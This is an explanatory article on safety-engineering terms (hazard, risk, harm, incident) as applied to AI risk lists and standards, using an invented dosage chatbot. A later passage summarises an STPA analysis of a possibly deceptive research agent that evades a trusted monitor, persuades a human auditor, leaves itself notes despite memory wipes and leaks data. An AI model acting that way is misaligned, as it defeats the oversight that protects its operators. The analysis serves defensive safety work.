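# Hazard, risk, harm and incident in the classification of AI risks

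## What are a hazard, a risk, a harm and an incident?

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, a harm is an injury or damage, a risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and an incident is an event that happened at a particular time and place. Engineers distinguish the four because they search a design for hazards, estimate the risks, try to prevent the harms and investigate the incidents.

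The many lists of "AI risks" published by researchers, companies and governments use the same words much more loosely. A single column headed "risk" might hold a property of a model (it invents facts), a kind of damage (loss of life) and a particular scandal from the news. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that AI authors often use "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, although the words mean different things in the fields they come from. Anyone who wants to rank or count such entries first has to work out what kind of thing each one is.

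### The Guide 51 definitions

Many safety standards take their vocabulary from Guide 51, a short document by ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) for the committees that draft such standards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as the root of many international standards on the risks that products pose to their users. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), is still in use, and IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it for settings where people and machines work together.

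ISO/IEC define harm as "injury or damage to the health of people ...", and build the other definitions on it. A harm is an outcome, such as a burn or a flooded basement.

A hazard is a "potential source of harm", so it is present whether or not it ever hurts anyone. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, give a hot surface, a sharp edge and a heavy load as examples. According to *hazard* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, a hazard may be named after its origin or after the harm expected from it, so "toxic hazard" and "drowning hazard" are both correct. An everyday name like "drowning hazard" can mislead, though, because the hazard is the water and drowning is the harm it could cause.

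Practitioners confuse these terms often enough that the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers, gives its readers a quiz on them. One entry, "possibility of a burn", describes part of a risk, though it looks like a hazard. A burn is a harm and "possibility" expresses a probability, but the phrase doesn't name what would cause the burn.

Between the source and the damage lies exposure. ISO/IEC use the term hazardous situation for a circumstance in which people, property or the environment face one or more hazards. Obi and colleagues, who want to stop robots from carrying out dangerous spoken commands, turn this into a formula:

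hs(η, p, s) ≜ Exposed(p, η, s)

Here η is a hazard, p is a person and s is a state of the world. The situation is hazardous when the conditions in s (where things are, when, and what can act on what) put the person within reach of the hazard. For example, one sample command asks a robot to bring hot coffee to the speaker's daughter. The coffee is a hazard even on a counter in an empty kitchen, but a hazardous situation also requires a person within its reach, such as a child with the coffee above her lap.

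Obi and colleagues depart from ISO/IEC Guide 51 by assigning a severity to each hazard, whereas the guide assigns severity to the harm. The guide's approach seems better because the same hazard can lead to harms of different severity. A cup of hot coffee, for example, can redden an adult's hand or put a toddler in hospital.

A hazardous event is an "event that can cause harm", such as the cup tipping over. The second edition of the guide, from 1999, used the term "harmful event", which ISO/IEC replaced in 2014. The newer term fits the definitions better, because the cup can tip over without harming anyone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the Guide 51 terms to safety cases for the most capable AI models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper suggests that the nearest equivalent to a hazardous event in AI alignment research is the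 "threat model", an account of how a system could come to do damage.

ISO/IEC define risk as the combination of how probable it is that harm will occur and how severe that harm would be. Unlike a hot cup, the child under it, the spill or the burn, a risk can't be observed directly, because it is a measure that somebody assigns to outcomes that may or may not happen. ISO/IEC attach it to a particular hazardous situation. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm, so it covers the whole pathway from source to damage.

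How to combine the two halves is left open. The simplest method is to multiply. If several outcomes are possible, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on and severities s₁, s₂ and so on, the risk is the expected value

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

*Definitions and Terminology* traces this reading to a paper that Abraham de Moivre published with the Royal Society in 1711. The reading requires severity to be measured in agreed units, such as deaths or the cost of repair. In their 1981 account, summarised in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Kaplan and Garrick keep the parts separate and describe a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. This description is longer, but it lets a reader tell a frequent nuisance from a rare catastrophe even when both have the same expected value. The ISO 31000 family of standards has a rival definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty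 on objectives", which *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) contrasts with the harm-based definition in the EU's AI Act.

Guide 51's list of definitions does not include "incident". In ordinary use, an incident is an event that happened on a particular day, in a particular place, to particular people or systems, and that somebody could write a report about. Definitions differ on whether an incident must also have caused harm.

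### Two probabilities instead of one

A single probability of harm leaves out detail, and manufacturers of medical devices have a way to split it into parts. Their risk management standard is ISO 14971, whose current edition is ISO's *Medical devices* (2019). It defines harm, hazard and hazardous situation as Guide 51 does, and it also covers software that is itself a medical device. *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*, a review of published guidance, identifies the British edition of ISO 14971 as the main document on which the British and American regulators agree.

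*Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a discussion thread among regulatory professionals, gives the usual wording of the split and places it in Annex C of the standard. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs. P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to harm. Then

probability of harm = P1 × P2

The formula P1 × P2 follows from conditional probability. If S is the hazardous situation and H is the harm, the probability of H is P(S) × P(H given S) plus P(not S) × P(H given not S). A hazard cannot injure a person it never reaches, so the second term is zero. The first term is P1 × P2, where P2 is the probability of harm *given* exposure. An estimate of P2 over all uses of a product, exposed or not, already includes P1, so multiplying it by P1 counts P1 twice.

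QbDVision, a software vendor, illustrates the formula with gas, where P1 is the probability of a leak and P2 is the probability that the leak causes an explosion. Separating the two is useful because different measures reduce them. Better pipes lower only P1, while a ban on naked flames lowers only P2. Severity is a third quantity, which a blast wall might reduce without changing either probability.

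### An invented example: the dosage chatbot

This example and its numbers are invented. A medical chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year about medicine doses. One answer in 1,000, or 100 a year, is dangerously wrong. Pharmacists, nurses and doctors catch most of these, but 20% go uncorrected and reach 20 patients a year. Two of those patients (10%) are injured each year.

P1, the probability that any given answer is dangerous and reaches a patient unchecked, is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. P2 is 0.1, so the probability of harm is 0.0002 × 0.1 = 0.00002 per answer, or 1 in 50,000.

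| Term | Kind of thing | In the example | Number per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | a source | a dangerously wrong dosage answer | 100 |
| Hazardous situation | a state of exposure | a patient has the wrong answer and nobody has checked it | 20 |
| Hazardous event | an event | the patient takes the wrong dose | between 2 and 20 |
| Harm | an outcome | an injury to the patient | 2 |
| Risk | a measure over possible outcomes | 1 chance in 50,000 per answer, together with the severity of the injury | not a count |
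| Incident | a dated event | on 3 March a patient takes double her dose on the chatbot's advice and goes to hospital | at least 2, more if near misses count |

The hazard in the first row of the table could also be the fault inside the chatbot or the wrong dose of medicine. The Johner Institute describes a similar difficulty with a program that displays the wrong medicine because of a bug. A patient takes the medicine and goes into allergic shock. The bug, the display and the medicine are all potential sources of harm, so all three fit the definition of a hazard. The institute suggests treating either the last link before exposure (the wrong medicine) or the device's incorrect outward behaviour (the wrong display) as the hazard. The table follows the second convention. A document from IMDRF, the forum in which medical device regulators coordinate their rules, likewise uses the term "information-related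 hazards" for hazards such as erroneous information, and lists a recommended dosage among the outputs of medical software (IMDRF, 2025).

Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, place the hazardous situation earlier. They work with programs that sort patients into sick and healthy, and they treat the wrong result itself as the hazardous situation, because a missed cancer is not yet an injury. (A few lines later they call its probability the probability of "the hazard", although they set out to distinguish the terms.) By their definition, the chatbot's P1 would be the full error rate, 0.001. P2 would then have to include the chance that nobody catches the error, making it 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The product is 0.00002 either way. The choice of hazardous situation changes which safeguards belong to P1 and which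 to P2, but it doesn't change the probability of harm as long as P1 and P2 refer to the same situation.

Haimerl and Reich reproduce probability bands from the guidance to ISO 14971. Probabilities of 1 in 1,000 or more are "frequent", those from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 are "probable", and those from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 are "occasional". The chatbot's error rate of 0.001 is therefore frequent, its P1 of 0.0002 is probable, and its probability of harm, 0.00002, is occasional. All three figures describe the chatbot correctly, but only the last belongs under "probability of harm" in a risk assessment. A company that reported the error rate there would overstate the probability of harm by a factor of 50.

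The unit of counting matters just as much. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a probability means little until one has fixed the event it refers to, and they compare it to a forecaster's 40% chance of rain. For the chatbot, 1 in 50,000 is a figure per answer. Over a year of 100,000 answers, and supposing that the answers are independent of one another, the probability of at least one injury is

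1 − (1 − 0.00002)^100,000 ≈ 0.86

So the developer can truthfully call an injury very unlikely while the hospital calls it very likely. Neither has stated the risk, because risk also depends on severity, which neither has mentioned. P1 and P2 are the same for two upset stomachs a year as for two deaths a year.

### How far to trust the numbers

Real software is harder to assess than an invented chatbot with a known error rate. IEC's *Medical device software* (2009) explains that software failures are systematic, whereas hardware wears out and fails at random. The probability of a software failure is very difficult to estimate, so in most cases assessors should judge the risk from such faults on severity alone. IMDRF still found no broad consensus on a method in 2025 and suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1, then estimating the remaining factors where possible.

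Applied to the chatbot, this means assuming that every answer is dangerously wrong. The probability of harm becomes 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per answer, or 2,000 injuries a year instead of 2. This calculation helps show how much depends on the pharmacist, since it estimates what would happen if the human checks were the only safeguard, but it is absurd as a forecast.

Dan O'Leary objects to splitting probability into P1 and P2 in a post reproduced in Bills (2023), *Probability of Occurrence*. He says manufacturers should never use the split, which he calls "pedagogical and not practical". He also notes that Annex C is informative and creates no requirements, and it is indeed labelled informative in ISO's table of contents. His objection has some force for a device with a rare bug that nobody has ever seen. It has less for a chatbot, because a tester can ask the system several thousand questions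 with known answers and count the dangerous responses. It is harder to learn how many wrong answers get past the pharmacist and how many of those injure someone, because that requires following patients after the conversation has ended. A developer that cannot do this has measured how often the hazard arises but does not know the risk.

The distinction between exposure and injury doesn't depend on exact numbers, however. A hospital that knows only that pharmacists catch "most" errors still knows that a wrong answer doesn't always injure a patient, because a pharmacist may catch it first.

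### Each one without the next

In the example, every injury implies that a patient was exposed to a wrong answer. But a wrong answer can occur without any patient being exposed to it, and a patient can be exposed without being injured.

Of the 100 dangerous answers in a year, 80 are checked before they reach a patient. For example, a nurse reads "50 mg", knows it should be 5 mg, and corrects it. The hazard was real, but no patient was in a hazardous situation. This is normal for most technology. ISO/IEC state that all products include hazards, and they define safety as freedom from risk that is not *tolerable*, where what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. They describe the common belief that "safe" means protected from all hazards as a misunderstanding. A product can therefore have many hazards and still be safe, or have only one and be very dangerous if that hazard kills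 a patient every week.

Of the 20 patients who receive an unchecked wrong answer, 18 come to no harm. One forgets to take the medicine. Another takes too much but happens to tolerate it. Both are hazardous situations without harm, and the second is also a hazardous event. Many safety engineers would call the second case a near miss and want it reported, since the same dose could harm a patient with weaker kidneys. Whether it counts as an incident depends on the register. If only injuries count, the chatbot causes 2 incidents a year. If every unchecked wrong answer counts, it causes 20, and if the wrong answers the nurse corrects count too, it causes 100.

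A risk can exist before anything has happened. On the morning the hospital switches the chatbot on, there have been no wrong answers, exposures, injuries or incidents, but the risk is already 1 injury per 50,000 answers, at whatever severity the medicines allow. In the first month the chatbot gives about 8,300 answers, and the expected number of injuries is 0.17, so the chance of a month without any is about 85%. Even a full year passes without an injury about one time in seven. If IEC is right that software fails systematically, the answers are not independent, because a chatbot that is wrong about one drug may be wrong for everyone who asks about it. With the same average of 2 injuries a year, such clustering makes years without injuries more common and bad years worse.

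## Why do standards and laws define risk in two different ways?

The figure of 1 injury per 50,000 answers describes a danger to patients. The company that sells the dosage chatbot might also lose its hospital contracts, overspend on computing or fall behind a competitor, and its managers would call all of these risks. Their usage fits ISO 31000, the general guideline on risk management for organisations, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO 31073, its companion vocabulary, has the same definition.

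The definitions differ because they serve different decisions. Guide 51 is for judging whether a product is safe enough for people who had no say in its design, while managers use ISO 31000 to decide what their organisation should attempt. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes that economists sometimes use "risk" to mean variability, and that in finance it may refer to uncertainty about returns. Using one word for both good and bad surprises is convenient for investors, who see them as part of the same spread of outcomes, but is of little use to a patient worried about harm.

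### What changes with the definition

Guide 51 defines risk in terms of injury and damage, regardless of the manufacturer's objectives. ISO 31000 defines it in terms of objectives, which the organisation chooses. If the chatbot company has an objective that no patient is harmed, an injury counts under both definitions. If its only objective is profit, an injury counts under ISO 31000 only to the extent that it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

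That is the extreme case. But ISO/IEC's guidance for AI, ISO/IEC 23894, which CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024) reproduces unchanged for Europe, advises organisations to monitor how their AI systems affect privacy, fairness, safety, employment and human rights, and to seek dialogue with outside groups. It therefore includes people outside the organisation as stakeholders, but the governing body still sets the "risk appetite", the amount of risk the organisation is willing to take. Under Guide 51, by contrast, the tolerable level of risk depends on the current values of society, which a company can't choose.

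The definitions also differ on whether gains count as risks. ISO 31000 includes uncertain deviations from objectives in either direction, so the possibility that the chatbot will halve the pharmacists' workload is a risk, just as a possible lawsuit is. Guide 51 covers only harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* reports that many experts disagree with including gains. It also finds ISO 31000 less suitable for advanced AI because the dangers reach far beyond the developer. Listing gains and losses in one register can also encourage people to add them up, even though the gain may go to the company and the loss to a patient. ISO 31000 does not require this, but its definition of risk allows it.

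Finally, "hazard" is central to Guide 51, which uses it to define "hazardous situation" and "hazardous event", but it is not among the eight terms that ISO 31000 defines. The nearest of those is "risk source", an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. ISO 31073 defines a hazard as a source of potential harm and notes that a hazard can be a risk source. A dangerously wrong dosage answer is both a hazard and a risk source, but a new tax or a shortage of trained programmers can be a risk source for the chatbot company without being a hazard to anybody.

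### Where the AI documents stand

The EU's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words as Guide 51. In the glossary of its due diligence guidance for AI companies, the OECD interprets "harm" in the Act as harm to public interests and to the fundamental rights that EU law protects. This harm may be material or immaterial, so it includes psychological and economic harm.

ISO/IEC 23894 takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000 and follows that standard clause by clause, often adding only that the older guidance applies. It states at the outset that the purpose of risk management is to create and protect value, and it describes the new risks that AI can introduce as risks "for an organization". It also warns that other international standards use "risk" only for negative outcomes. This difference "can often cause confusion" for people trying to follow a standard properly, according to CEN-CENELEC's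 edition.

NIST, the American standards institute, mixes the two approaches in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023). It describes risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. This definition has two parts, like the one in Guide 51, but the consequences can be positive or negative, as in ISO 31000. NIST also lists harm to organisations, including their reputations, alongside harm to people and ecosystems.

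The OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises define risk as the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society, including impacts that a company is linked to only through its business relationships. The OECD calls this approach "outward-facing". The definition leaves out severity, which companies consider later, when they decide what to address first. In its AI guidance, the OECD also uses "risk" to include AI incidents, so the word covers injuries that have already happened as well as those that might.

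| Document | What risk is | Whose interests count | Do gains count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | probability of harm combined with its severity | people, property, the environment | no |
| EU AI Act | the same | public interests and fundamental rights | no |
| ISO 31000, ISO 31073, ISO/IEC 23894 | effect of uncertainty on objectives | the organisation's, with others as stakeholders | yes |
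| NIST framework | an event's probability combined with the magnitude of its consequences | people, organisations, ecosystems | yes |
| OECD guidelines for enterprises | likelihood of adverse impacts | people, the environment, society | no |

### The dispute over the European standard

The AI Act sets out what providers of high-risk AI systems must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Article 9 requires a risk management system, and *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes a future standard on AI risk management that should help providers apply the article. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The existing standard ISO/IEC 23894 looked like a candidate because CEN and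 CENELEC had already adopted it.

Soler Garrido and colleagues (2024), at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, objected in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that the existing international standards define risk from the point of view of an organisation and its objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Their argument is stronger than the possible reply that a company using ISO 31000 can make compliance with the Act one of its objectives. Compliance would then compete with the company's other objectives, but a legal requirement is meant to apply regardless of them.

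The European committee's draft is consistent with their position. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228) uses Guide 51 as the source for its definitions of hazard, hazardous situation and risk. An informative annex covers ISO 31000, and the scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". That exclusion may have been added late. A Slovenian summary in the catalogue entry, apparently from an earlier version, still mentions effects on organisations and the market. The European trade union confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (ETUC, 2026) also reports a revised scope when the draft went to the Commission in December 2025.

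People who prepared early for the EU AI Act could easily have picked the ISO definition of risk instead of the Act's. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* bases its machine-readable vocabulary of AI risks on ISO 31000, ISO 31073 and ISO/IEC 23894 because these were strong candidates for harmonisation. It also cautions that the European standards may not fully match the Act's terminology.

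The draft also departs from Guide 51. CEN-CENELEC add interference with fundamental rights to the definition of harm, and they count damage to property or the environment only where it can lead to injury or such interference. They take their definition of severity from a different guide, written for medical devices, which defines it as a measure of the possible consequences of a *hazard*. Their definition of risk, however, refers to the severity of the *harm*, which can be rated differently from that of the hazard, as with the cup of hot coffee.

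In late 2026, prEN 18228 is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC sent it to their national members for comment on 7 May 2026, about fifteen months after the due date in the catalogue. The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German enquiry as running from 11 September to 11 November. The forecast publication date in the catalogue is 30 March 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards, under which the committee can skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and leave all comments for the next version. If the committee uses this procedure for prEN 18228, the confusion over severity could remain in the published standard.

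The first standard that the Commission cited for the AI Act, EN 18286, supports the rules on quality management in Article 17, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026) by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. It gives no presumption of conformity with Article 9. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the announcement to 19 October. The duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators postponed these dates partly because the standards were late, but did not make the dates depend on the standards. Providers may therefore have only a few months with the finished standards before they have to comply.

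### Risk as a set of triplets

Guide 51 leaves open how much detail a statement of risk needs. Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition demands a good deal. For them a risk is a set of triplets,

R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …}

where each s is a scenario, p is its likelihood and x is its consequence.

Suppose the chatbot's 2 injuries a year divide as follows (the numbers are again invented, and likelihood is given as an expected number per year).

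| Scenario: a patient takes the wrong dose of … | Expected number per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| a painkiller | 1.5 | a day of nausea |
| a blood thinner | 0.49 | a stay in hospital |
| a chemotherapy drug | 0.01 | death |

Adding upwards from the worst row gives 0.01 deaths a year, 0.5 injuries at least as bad as a hospital stay, and 2 injuries of any kind. These running totals form what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. The curve shows that a hospital can expect about one death a century and about one hospital stay or worse every two years. The total of 2 injuries a year doesn't show how often injuries of each severity occur.

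Many lists of AI risks contain entries like "medical misinformation". This is a heading that covers all three rows of the table and many other scenarios. It isn't a risk on Kaplan and Garrick's account, because it specifies no scenario, likelihood or consequence. Adding the score "high" doesn't help much, because the reader can't tell whether the score reflects the frequent nausea or the rare death.

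Scores also depend on how finely a list divides the scenarios. The painkiller scenario ranks first by frequency, at 1.5 expected cases a year. Splitting it evenly into twelve brands of painkiller would give each brand 0.125 expected cases a year and put it below the blood thinner, although nothing would have changed for the patients. The split would change the ranking of categories but not the running totals, since the twelve new rows still add up to 1.5.

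*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* similarly criticizes how AI developers estimate risk. Developers mostly measure what their models can do, and the paper argues that these capabilities are sources of risk. A test score is therefore an input to a risk model, as is the chatbot's error rate of 1 in 1,000. The risk model's output should be expressed in units of harm and likelihood.

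A short list of category names is still a useful reminder, because somebody who has never thought about medical misinformation won't write any scenarios for it. CEN-CENELEC's draft likewise has a step for identifying hazards, "risk scenarios" and hazardous situations before the step for estimating risk.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Researchers who study floods and earthquakes divide risk differently, into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For example, the hazard might be a flood of a certain frequency and depth. Exposure is the people and buildings in its way, and vulnerability is how badly the flood would affect them. A flood in an empty valley poses no risk to life, and the same flood poses less risk to a town of houses on stilts than to a town of houses with basements. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction adds a fourth component, people's capacity to cope.

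Writers often shorten this to risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The UN office speaks more loosely of a function of these factors, but for the chatbot the product happens to work. There are 100 dangerous answers a year (hazard), 20% of them reach a patient unchecked (exposure), and 10% of those patients suffer an injury (vulnerability), so

100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 injuries a year

The first two factors together correspond to P1 in the medical device formula, and the third corresponds to P2. Separating vulnerability is useful when different people use the same product. On a ward for patients with failing kidneys, perhaps 30% of those who got a wrong answer would be harmed, so the chatbot would cause 6 injuries a year there with the same software and the same number of errors. The word "hazard" can confuse readers because disaster researchers include frequency in their description of a hazard,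 while a Guide 51 hazard is only a source of harm and has no probability of its own.

In *Taking AI risks seriously*, Novelli and colleagues (2023) apply this scheme to the AI Act. They take it from the UN's climate panel, which also counts people's responses to a danger as part of risk. They object that the Act assigns AI systems to risk categories largely by field of use, because two systems in the same field can differ greatly in how many people they reach and how vulnerable those people are. They would rather assess concrete scenarios, in which hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response interact, and then weigh the competing interests with a test of proportionality. This would fit the Act's own definition of risk better than the categories do. It would also be slower and less predictable, so a company that wants to know whether the law applies to it has good reason to prefer a fixed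 list.

The draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC contains part of the idea. It defines a vulnerable group as people whose circumstances or protected characteristics make them "more exposed to risk", and it includes everyone under 18. This wording merges exposure with vulnerability, which the disaster researchers treat separately. For example, a child who never uses the chatbot is vulnerable to a wrong dose but not exposed to one.

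### Can a right have a probability and a severity?

These methods suit injuries, which people can count. The AI Act also covers fundamental rights, for which such calculations look doubtful. Suppose that employees of the chatbot company read patients' conversations without permission. Nobody becomes ill as a result, and the patients may never find out. One objection to calculating this risk is that such an infringement has no measurable severity. Another is that a court decides whether it is an infringement, and its judgement is not a random event with a frequency.

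CEN-CENELEC's draft gives partial answers to both. It defines harm to rights as *interference*, an impairment of the protection that a right provides, which can occur without any detriment. Someone who opens another person's private data without consent interferes with that person's privacy even if nothing follows. This makes the probability easier to handle, because an auditor can count how many conversations the employees opened. If the company reads every conversation as a matter of policy, the probability is 1. The assessor still faces the legal question, but mostly when deciding what to count.

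A note in the draft allows severity to be measured without numbers. An assessor could use ordered bands such as "minor" and "grave", as the UK government does for very different threats in its National Risk Register. The assessor also doesn't have to multiply probability by severity, and can instead give a pair such as "probable, grave".

But bands do not settle how to compare one right with another, and assessors have no agreed scale for judging whether ten thousand opened conversations are worse than one person wrongly refused treatment. The draft separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which can lawfully be limited under certain conditions. The only acceptable level of interference with an absolute right is none, so trade-offs make no sense. For a qualified right, the assessor has to judge whether the interference is justified. The objection still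 largely applies here, because two careful people can disagree even if neither has estimated anything wrongly.

A company can estimate the chance that a court will fine it and the likely size of the fine, but these figures measure a risk to the company, in the ISO 31000 sense. If patients never discover that somebody read their conversations, the chance of a fine is close to zero, but the interference is just as extensive.

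### "Reputational damage to the provider"

The same switch can happen in a single entry of a risk register. Suppose the chatbot company writes down "reputational damage to the provider". A newspaper might report on a patient's overdose, and a hospital might then cancel its contract. Under ISO 31000 this belongs in the register, because it is an uncertain effect on the company's objective of keeping its customers (though a full entry would add the source, the event and the likelihood to this consequence). It is not a risk under Guide 51, because a lost contract is neither an injury nor damage to property or the environment. CEN-CENELEC also exclude it from their draft, because it is a risk that an organisation faces.

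The choice affects what the company does next. Suppose such a story has a 5% chance of appearing each year and would cost the company €400,000, so the expected loss is €20,000 a year. For €5,000 a year, the company's lawyers can add a confidentiality clause to the contracts that cuts the chance to 1% and the expected loss to €4,000. For €60,000 a year, the company could hire an extra pharmacist, who would halve the share of wrong answers that reach patients unchecked. That would prevent one injury a year and, if the chance of a story falls in proportion, save €10,000 in expected losses. A manager who looks only at reputation would choose the clause, and patients would still suffer 2 injuries a year. Because the clause prevents no injuries, a safety engineer working from Guide 51 wouldn't list it as a safeguard.

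A company that has made patient safety an objective could also reach the engineer's conclusion under ISO 31000, but the entry as written gives it no reason to. The entry would be acceptable under NIST's framework, which counts harm to an organisation's reputation. If the chatbot falsely tells patients that a named doctor has lost her licence, it damages her reputation rather than the company's, and the European draft could count that as harm if it interferes with her fundamental rights. Guide 51's own definition would count it only if it damaged her health.

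## What is the hazard when the system is an AI model?

Engineers readily call a circular saw's blade or a toaster's mains voltage a hazard. The dosage chatbot produces only text, so its hazard is harder to identify. Medical device manufacturers met this difficulty earlier, because ISO 14971 lists incorrect information, in a manual or on a display, as an example of a hazard, alongside chemicals, heat and electrical energy. According to the Johner Institute, this example often causes confusion, since information can't injure anyone directly. A wrong number on a screen harms a patient only if someone believes it and the patient takes the tablets.

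That is why some manufacturers call only the wrong medicine the hazard, while others, as in the chatbot example, count the wrong information itself. The institute admits that counting the information does not fit the definition of a hazardous situation well, because the medicine reaches the patient's body and the display does not. For a toxic coating or a live metal casing, the two conventions identify the same hazard, since the faulty part also touches the patient. They differ only for information, which is nearly all that a language model produces.

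People who write about AI have called at least five different things the hazard, not only these two links, and the chatbot has an example of each.

| What the author calls the hazard | Entry for the dosage chatbot |
|---|---|
| a state of the whole system | an unchecked wrong dose stands in a patient's treatment plan |
| a behaviour or output | the chatbot gives a dangerously wrong dose |
| a capability | the chatbot knows which doses kill |
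| a use by a malicious person | somebody asks the chatbot how to poison a relative |
| a flaw in data or design | the chatbot's drug data are two years out of date |

Guide 51 doesn't rule any of them out, because each is a potential source of harm. But the choice affects how long the list is, which safeguards follow from it and what its numbers measure.

### A state of the whole system

Engineers use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) to analyse hazards in aviation, rail and defence. Its handbook, by Leveson and Thomas, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, contrasts this with the traditional idea of a hazard as a source of harm that typically arises when a component fails. An STPA hazard can arise even when every component works as designed.

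In STPA, the system includes people as well as software, here the nurses and the pharmacist as well as the chatbot, so a wrong answer that a nurse corrects at once is not yet a hazard. An unchecked wrong dose in a treatment plan is a hazard, because a patient with failing kidneys could take it and die. An STPA hazard is closer to what Guide 51 calls a hazardous situation, and the hospital would count about 20 hazards a year instead of 100. The definition does not include probability, so the analyst asks whether some environment would turn the state into a loss, but not how often that environment occurs.

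Mylius tried the method on an imagined deployment from a published sketch of a safety case. In it, an AI company lets a language model agent write code and run experiments for its confidential research. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so it adds safeguards that should work even if the agent tries to deceive people. A weaker but trusted model checks the agent's work, a human auditor inspects suspicious results, and a software layer wipes the agent's memory.

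The analysis has four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius focused on the loss of intellectual property and on one of 18 hazards, that the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders. Each hazard is then restated as a constraint, such as that the agent must not transmit such data. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who can give commands to whom and who receives feedback. Third, the analyst asks whether each command could be unsafe if it is not given, or if it is given wrongly, at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. Fourth, the analyst looks for reasons why that might happen.

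One unsafe command is a shutdown that comes too late. The team in charge of the safeguards notices an attempt to steal data, but the company wants to finish an urgent project and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. In another scenario, a bug makes the memory wipe fail, and nothing in the system checks whether the wipe worked. The agent might also leave notes for itself in ordinary files, or persuade the human auditor to approve malicious code.

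Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The late shutdown makes this plausible, because no test of the model alone would reveal who has authority over whom. But the evidence is too thin to compare the methods well. The deployment was hypothetical, no second team analysed it without STPA, and the published sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also allows that other systematic methods might find the same causes. To illustrate the effort involved, the paper cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in the company's services. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

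The four hazards that Mylius shows in the example don't quite match the handbook's definition. They are all actions of the agent, such as installing a backdoor, whereas the handbook defines a hazard as a state, such as the agent having access to both the confidential code and an unmonitored channel to the internet. One of the four is transmitting the code, and a team that waits for that to happen is too late to prevent the loss.

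All six losses in the analysis are the AI company's, including fines and damage to its reputation. STPA permits this because it defines a loss as anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, which is broader than Guide 51's definition of harm. A full analysis could add other stakeholders' losses, and Mylius gives national security as an example. The list of hazards therefore depends on which stakeholders the analyst consults at the start.

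### A behaviour or an output

Heidy Khlaaf wrote *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* in 2023 partly to stop people who write about AI from using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. She defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm. A risk adds the probability and severity of that hazard becoming reality. "Threat" is a security term for an undesirable event that can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. She worries that people who borrow a term from another field tend to borrow its methods too, and may then apply them to something they were never meant to measure.

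She illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with a row like this one.

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| a language model writes biased text that harms or favours some groups more than others | critical: for example, incitement or discrimination that may injure several people, physically or mentally | occasional: between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, or several times |

The hazard here is an output. The row is much more useful than an entry that just says "bias", because it lists the text, the severity of its consequences and the likelihood separately. But the severity rating refers to the injuries that might follow, while the likelihood rating seems to refer to the biased text, since Khlaaf later explains that the risk score multiplies the probability of a *hazard condition* by its severity. Under Guide 51, the likelihood should be the probability of the injuries, which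 is lower unless every piece of biased text injures somebody. Rating the dosage chatbot the same way as this row would give a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 50,000.

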